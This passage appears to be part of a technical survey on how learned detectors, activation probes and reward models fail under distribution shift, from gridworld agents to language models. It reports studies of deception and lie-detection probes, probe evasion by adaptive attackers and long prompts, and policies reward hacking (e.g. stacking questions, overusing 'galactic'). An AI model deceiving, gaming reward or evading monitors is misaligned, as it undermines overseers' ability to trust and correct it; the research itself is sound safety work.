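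Some environments need more varied training levels than others. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in one corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region where it could appear, the agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute goal. Ordinary training was reliable in two of the three environments only when this share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

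They also prove why a small share of levels that separate the two goals may not work. Let $\alpha$ be that share, and let the reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses reward only in those levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at this one. Similarly, a detector can have a low average training error despite rare mistakes.

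Their remedy is to pick training levels by regret, the gap between the reward the agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned. Levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal have high regret, so they come up more often. In the maze where the cheese is usually in a corner, all versions of this method worked with a share of 1%. The strongest version, which also edited levels and calculated the maximum reward exactly, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But a version that estimated the maximum from experience did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

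The equivalent for a detector would be to pick the levels where it makes the most mistakes, which requires correct labels in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar assumption about the reward. If no available level separates the features, selection alone cannot provide the missing cases, but editing levels can still create them.

### When reachable states help with unreachable ones

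Exploration can still improve a detector's scores on some states that the agent can't reach. In the corridor without stems, the linear detector scores a green apple ½ after training on greedy runs. Adding the lava to the training data moves all the weight to roundness, so the green apple scores 1, even though no policy could reach it.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for whole policies, using the example of a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starting arm, and the agent can also move directly from the end of one arm to the next. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees only four of the 16 pairings of colour and arm, so the colour perfectly predicts the right action. If the agent also visits the other arms, it sees all 16, and the colour no longer predicts the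 right action. It is then more likely to act correctly on a new background colour, which no action could have produced in training. The researchers compare this to data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images.

Their method, Explore-Go, changes how each training run begins:

1. The designer sets a maximum $K$, and the method draws a random number of steps between 0 and $K$.
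2. For that many steps, an exploration policy acts without regard to reward.
3. The agent takes over and treats wherever it is as its starting state.
4. The agent trains only on the steps it took itself.

On the cross, Explore-Go with random actions and $K = 8$ did significantly better on new colours than ordinary training did. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, Explore-Go seemed better in three games and slightly worse in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy, which used $K = 200$ and a bonus for unfamiliar observations, didn't reach many interesting new states.

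A second paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), has stronger results. The researchers trained agents on 200 layouts of Four Rooms, a gridworld with movable doorways, and tested them on 200 others that the agents could not reach from the first set. Explore-Go improved test performance with two learning algorithms, even though agents using it trained on fewer steps. It also helped in a maze where the agent saw only a first-person view.

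An agent that kept exploring throughout training covered more of Four Rooms than Explore-Go but did worse on the test layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate training targets. A DQN computes these targets partly from its own value estimate for the next state, which is often poor after an exploratory step. Explore-Go avoids the problem by discarding the data from its exploration phase.

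A detector with correct labels doesn't have this problem, so its designer could keep the exploration frames and might gain more from them than these agents did. Neither paper includes a test of this, and most of their tasks involved reaching a location.

### Saying which part changed

A detector that passes one test may fail another, so a result is useful only if the designer records what changed. Wibowo and colleagues divide one step of interaction into five parts:

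$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

The factors correspond to the starting state, the way the state produces an observation $o$, the choice of action, the environment's response and the reward. The choice of action counts as changed only if the policy runs differently, for example if its numbers are rounded to run on cheaper hardware. Any factor can change between training and use, during use while the agent is still learning, or both.

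A change in starting states or in how the environment responds to actions can expose a detector to new states. A change in observations, such as a moved camera, makes familiar states look different. A change in reward matters only if the detector is still learning from reward. These factors don't include ordinary policy learning, so the detector's designer has to test for it separately.

Measurements that Wibowo and colleagues took from published benchmarks show that the result of one test can be a poor guide to the result of another. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance under large colour changes and 81% under large camera changes. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% under the colour changes and 43% under the camera changes, so PIE-G did better on the first test and SGQN on the second. For HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, random noise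 in the observations reduced the return by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size in the actions reduced it by 34%.

In their own experiments, three algorithms learned to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid, and one factor changed after 250 of 400 runs. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 based on its success before and after the change and how fast it recovered. When obstacles began to move, the DQN scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell, PPO scored higher than the DQN, 0.73 to 0.53. Results varied widely between the five repetitions, so small differences are unreliable. Like the tests in Amidar, these experiments measure performance, not the accuracy of concept labels.

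### Warnings that need no labels

Once a detector is in use, there are usually no correct labels to check it against. Disagreement between several detectors, or a high unfamiliarity score for an observation, can still be a sign that the detector may be wrong.

LICORICE uses disagreement to choose which states to label, and the same measure can serve as an alarm. The corridor shows what it depends on. Train several copies of the two-feature linear detector on the greedy runs, each from different starting weights $a$ for red and $b$ for round. Training changes both weights by the same amount until they sum to 1, so each copy's score for the lava is

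$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

All copies agree on the apple and on bare floor. On the lava, they differ only because of their starting weights. If those weights vary with a standard deviation of 1, the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is a clear warning. If the weights' standard deviation is only 0.01, as it might be when starting weights are small, the scores are all within a few hundredths of ½, so the copies barely disagree.

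Disagreement between copies of the detector misses errors that come from a bias all the copies share. For example, if the camera renders red at double strength, copies with small starting weights all score the lava at about 0.8. They agree on the wrong answer, and their scores don't look uncertain, as scores near ½ would. Copies with different architectures or input features are less likely to share a bias.

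Novelty scores compare a new observation with the training data. Witty and colleagues made this comparison using the activations in their network's last layer, and found that performance was worst in the states furthest from the training data. This supports using novelty as a warning in Amidar. They also point out that a network could fail by giving different states the same internal representation. For example, a detector whose last layer represents only "red" gives the apple and the lava the same activations. The distance between them is then zero, so the score doesn't flag the state the detector gets wrong. Measuring novelty with a separate encoder, such as a pretrained one, reduces this risk but may cause more false alarms, since a new floor texture is unfamiliar even if the detector handles it correctly.

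Some changes leave the observations looking normal. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Then the probabilities swap, and somebody mirrors the camera. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so no statistic of these first observations can reveal the change, but a detector for "left" is now always wrong. The agent could notice the change only by moving and seeing itself go the wrong way.

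An agent that stays in the corridor never triggers a lava alarm, so a log without alarms doesn't show that the detector classifies lava correctly.

### A test for the corridor detector

The following test would find the errors described so far. It assumes an "apple" detector trained on greedy runs, with the lava three steps up the passage.

The first step is to list the features that coincide with the concept. On the greedy route, the apple is the only red thing, the only round thing, and the only thing in the fourth cell. The detector may have learned to identify the apple by any of these features.

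**2. Testing on whole held-out runs.** The detector should make no mistakes on these runs. If it does, something is wrong with the training, and the later steps can wait until that is fixed. A useful baseline is a detector that always outputs "no", which is right in 12 of the 13 cells. Accuracy of 92% only matches this baseline, so it is better to count false alarms and missed apples separately.

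**3. Collecting off-policy states.** In a simulator, the tester can place the agent in each of the 13 cells. If that isn't possible, the tester can let the greedy policy run to a chosen cell and then have the agent take ten random actions. From the opening, these actions reach the lava about 14% of the time, so 30 attempts have a 99% chance of reaching it at least once. A tester who doesn't know which cell matters can make 30 attempts from each of the nine cells before the goal, for a total of 270 runs. Ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration needs about 300,000 runs for the same 99% chance.

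Testers can create states the agent could not reach by editing the environment, changing one thing at a time. The edits should make each rule they suspect the detector of using give a wrong answer in at least one state.

| Test state | Correct answer | "Red" | "Round" | "Fourth cell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple, fourth cell (on-policy) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bare floor, second cell (on-policy) | no | no | no | no |
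| Lava (off-policy) | no | **yes** | no | no |
| Green apple, fourth cell (unreachable) | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Red apple, second cell (unreachable) | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Bare floor, fourth cell (unreachable) | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Grey stone, round, fourth cell (unreachable) | no | no | **yes** | **yes** |

The bold entries are mistakes. All three rules pass both on-policy tests. "Round means apple" also passes the lava test and fails only on the stone.

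**5. The tester should vary the lighting and camera noise from image to image and report each row separately.** If the detector makes no mistakes on 300 independently varied images of a state, its error rate there is probably below 1%. An average over all rows would depend on how many rows of each kind the tester included.

**6. Camera changes.** This step repeats the rows with camera changes that are likely when the detector is in use, such as a different angle, again one at a time.

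**7. Warning check.** The test also records the disagreement and novelty scores for every row. If the detector is wrong in a row where both scores are low, neither score will flag that mistake when the detector is in use.

If the detector fails on the stone, the designer can add labeled stones to the training data. The stone is then no longer a fair test, so the next version of the detector needs to be tested on a new round object, such as a brown ball.

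## Detectors applied to language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the finished text. The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that it answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in $y$.

Researchers use two main kinds of detector with this policy. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and outputs whether a concept such as "this reply is harmful" applies. A reward model scores whole responses, and developers train the policy to get high scores. Both detectors learn from a limited set of texts and can be wrong about texts that differ from those.

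### What carries over from the corridor

A language model gives every token some probability, so no response has probability zero and the coverage ratio $C$ is always finite. But $C$ can still be far too large to guarantee anything. If a new policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a response twice as likely as the old policy did, the ratio for that response is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

The biggest difference is pretraining. A detector in a gridworld may learn only from the agent's runs, while a probe or reward model starts from a network already trained on a wide variety of text. That network may well represent "rude" and "harmful" as separate features. But as with the pretrained image encoders, the detector's own training examples must still distinguish the two, and they can't if every harmful example is also rude.

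Missing examples are also easier to supply for a language model. A designer can have the model process any text, whoever wrote it, which is like placing the corridor agent in any cell. But the designer still has to know which texts are missing.

Unlike the corridor detector, a probe takes its input from the policy's own network, so training the policy changes that input even when the text is the same.

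### Probes trained on text from other models

Labelled examples of harmful or deceptive replies are scarce, so designers usually ask another language model to write them. Kirch and colleagues studied how the method used to generate such data affects probes. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that they found the effect varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form.

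Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, to detect three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure somebody, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The training sets contained 10 to 590 conversations written by four other models. Each concept came in four to six kinds. For instruction following, one kind of failure was an unjustified refusal and another was contradicting a document the user had supplied.

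The table shows how well a probe trained on one kind recognised the concept in the others. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Concept | Conversations written by models | Conversations from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

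A probe that has learned to spot refusals therefore does only slightly better than guessing on other ways of ignoring an instruction. The poor performance comes from the training data, because probes of the same type reached about 0.98 on all three concepts when they were trained on the test distributions. Training on 590 conversations generated from a general description of instruction following gave only 0.71 for that concept.

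A detector needs only a few training examples of each kind of conversation. Between 7 and 11 generated conversations of the right kind typically gave half of the possible improvement. The difficulty is finding out which kinds exist. Similarly, the corridor agent needs to visit the lava only once, but it may never do so.

These experiments compare kinds of text, so they don't isolate the effect of who wrote it. If other models' text were the main problem, training on the monitored model's own text should solve it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this on lie detection. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted its earlier ones. In one setting, they threatened a chess program with deletion if it played too well. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether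 the models had lied, which changes the network itself instead of adding a probe.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on one kind of pretended inability recognised another, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. Using the model's own lies didn't prevent this, because each type of lie still had distinctive wording.

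Some of the failure may be due to the labels. A second model checked them and changed about 25%. Some labels are also debatable, since an actor reading a false line arguably isn't lying. Combining more types of lie in training didn't improve transfer, which would make sense if the types don't share a single concept.

Transfer can work much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple cases of instructed dishonesty and role-play, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence. Unrelated chats are easy to distinguish from deception, so the false alarm rate could be higher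 on honest conversations about fraud.

A probe for the same concept can transfer in one model and not in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect agreement with a user's false claims and tested them on agreement with a user's opinions, and vice versa. The probes lost little accuracy in Gemma-3-12B but a lot in Llama-3.1-8B. Restricting the probe can help, as it did for the linear detector in the corridor. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports better transfer between datasets for probes that use only a few directions, found by having the model play harmless and harmful characters.

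### Long prompts and attackers

Some probes check what users write, so users determine which texts the probes have to classify. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss harmful content in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 1 each and all others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 20,000. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest score, which doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer. This improved results on long prompts and avoided training on them, which would have required more than ten times the resources. They found that good results across all their tests required both a suitable probe design and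 varied training data.

They also combined the probe with a language model that judged only the prompts whose probe scores were neither clearly high nor clearly low. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of prompts. However, none of these methods did much against attackers who adapted their prompts to the detector. Such attackers are the kind of opponent that the earlier worst-case theorems assume, one who chooses the states where the detector fails.

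### When the model changes under the probe

A developer may update a model and keep the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether old probes still work after an update, using two open models, four concepts and twelve kinds of update. The test prompts stayed the same, so any drop in a probe's performance came from changes in the activations.

Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when combined with quantization. Drops this large were most common for probes that detect private information (57% of all cases) and least common for probes that detect prompts calling for a refusal (8%).

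New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan also repaired every seriously affected probe by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labels.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports much smaller losses in a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100. Its probes used the same dataset as Duan's refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four, and this probably explains part of the difference.

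### How a reward model loses accuracy

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. An annotator chooses the better of two responses to a prompt, and training fits a score $r$ so that

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The responses come from an early version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data.

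Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what follows. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human annotators and labeled comparisons for smaller reward models. As a policy trained on a small model's scores, those scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score was close to

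$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the setup. Under the formula, the policy's score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its initial value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of the $\beta$ term, to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

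They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the constants don't change. Each round then adds $R(d/k)$, for a total of

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore gains $\beta d \log k$. At a fixed distance, the second round adds about $0.69\,\beta d$ and the fourth about $0.29\,\beta d$. Retraining does not remove errors in the $\alpha$ term, such as noise in the scores.

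### Retraining with fresh samples

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this kind of retraining over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a gold model labeled them, and a new reward model trained on the results. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed each round. When policies moved very far from the starting point, the gold score became negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method.

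Reward models did best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds, as one would expect from DAgger. Restarting the policy from its initial version each round also helped. Apart from the gold model, the models had at most 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

An experiment with a much larger policy was less successful. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies for clinical counselling. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. They then listed the behaviours that policies had used to exploit the reward model, such as stacking several questions in one reply, and trained a new reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus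 about 15,000 that marked these behaviours as worse. A policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too, mostly in new ways.

The reward model's test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, since it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% afterwards. This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' results, because Baldo and colleagues retrained only once and used the old reward model to help select the preferred responses, so some of its errors could have passed into the new data.

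Their own method does not change the reward model but corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, another language model examines 32 recent responses and can propose a penalty for a behaviour that seems to earn undeserved reward. The policy then loses 0.5 points for each penalised behaviour in a response. With this method, the counselling score ended at 3.80. The method can only penalise behaviours that the policy already shows.

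The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when developers update the reward model along with the policy, the two may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Fresh human labels are expensive, so some methods reuse the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on its original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy $\pi_i$ would be likely to write:

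$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote them. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, the first reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved away, and a reweighted one was accurate again near the new policy.

With language models, the weights can become enormous, and the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If both responses in a pair are 100 tokens long and every token has become twice as likely, the weight is $2^{200}$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which leaves little of the original correction, since this step alone would turn $2^{200}$ into 1.15.

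Their method still raised the policy's win rate in a summarisation task from 59.6% to 71.7%. But it also penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the initial policy. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require the reweighted reward model. Each figure comes from a single run.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model on the current policy's responses, using labels from the reward model itself. Responses that score clearly above the average for their prompt are labelled good, and those clearly below it are labelled bad. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the updated model also did better. The method can make roughly correct scores more accurate. However, if the reward model scores a poor response clearly above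 average, the method labels that response good and may reinforce the mistake.

A reward model doesn't always fail when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a language-model judge against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers for all 100 steps, so the policy had not learned to get inflated rewards for wrong answers. This comparison tests the judge more directly than benchmark accuracy does, because it uses the responses the policy writes as it changes. However, it requires questions with known answers, and 100 steps is a short run.

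Keeping the policy close to its starting point, another common precaution, may not always help. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained policies first on fixed data and then with reinforcement learning. The policies that stayed closer to a reference model in the first phase exploited the reward model more in the second. The experiment used one model and one set of maths problems.

### Losing variety during training

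Language models normally choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so their text varies without added exploration. Reinforcement learning often lowers the entropy of these probabilities, which makes the choice less random. Control researchers use entropy bonuses to counter the same tendency. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy wrote less varied responses, and that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common training algorithm, keeps reinforcing the answers in which the model is already most confident. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simplified problem that GRPO and an older algorithm lose variety without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

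Researchers disagree on how much this matters for solving problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reports that pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, can fall for large $k$ even while the ordinary success rate rises, as Sun and colleagues found in robot policies. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent decline, but it tested only up to ten attempts. Both results could be right, because if training reduces the chance of solving a problem from 1% to zero, pass@10 on that problem falls by about 10 percentage points and pass@256 by about 92.

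For a detector, the variety of the text matters more than the number of problems solved. Baldo and colleagues measured this variety directly in policies trained on the reward model alone. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a creative writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

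New comparisons from such a policy may not reveal the problem. Annotators can show that they dislike "galactic" only if one story in a pair contains it and the other doesn't. If a share $p$ of stories contains the word, this happens in $2p(1-p)$ of random pairs, which is half of them when $p$ is 50% but only about 2% when $p$ is 99%. Comparisons from earlier policies still include such pairs, which is a good reason to keep them.

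Low entropy can also keep a policy from benefiting from a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same policy instead of restarting it, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the entropy the policy had lost earlier.

The variety available at the start of reinforcement learning comes from pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how much of it a model acquires by learning to predict the next token. Its measure of coverage depends on how many of the responses in the training text the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. A single very rare response can make the coverage ratio $C$ enormous, but it affects this measure less. The paper proves that coverage can improve faster than the usual training loss and, unlike that loss, doesn't get worse just because texts are longer. The theorem applies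 to the model before reinforcement learning, which can then make some responses rare again.
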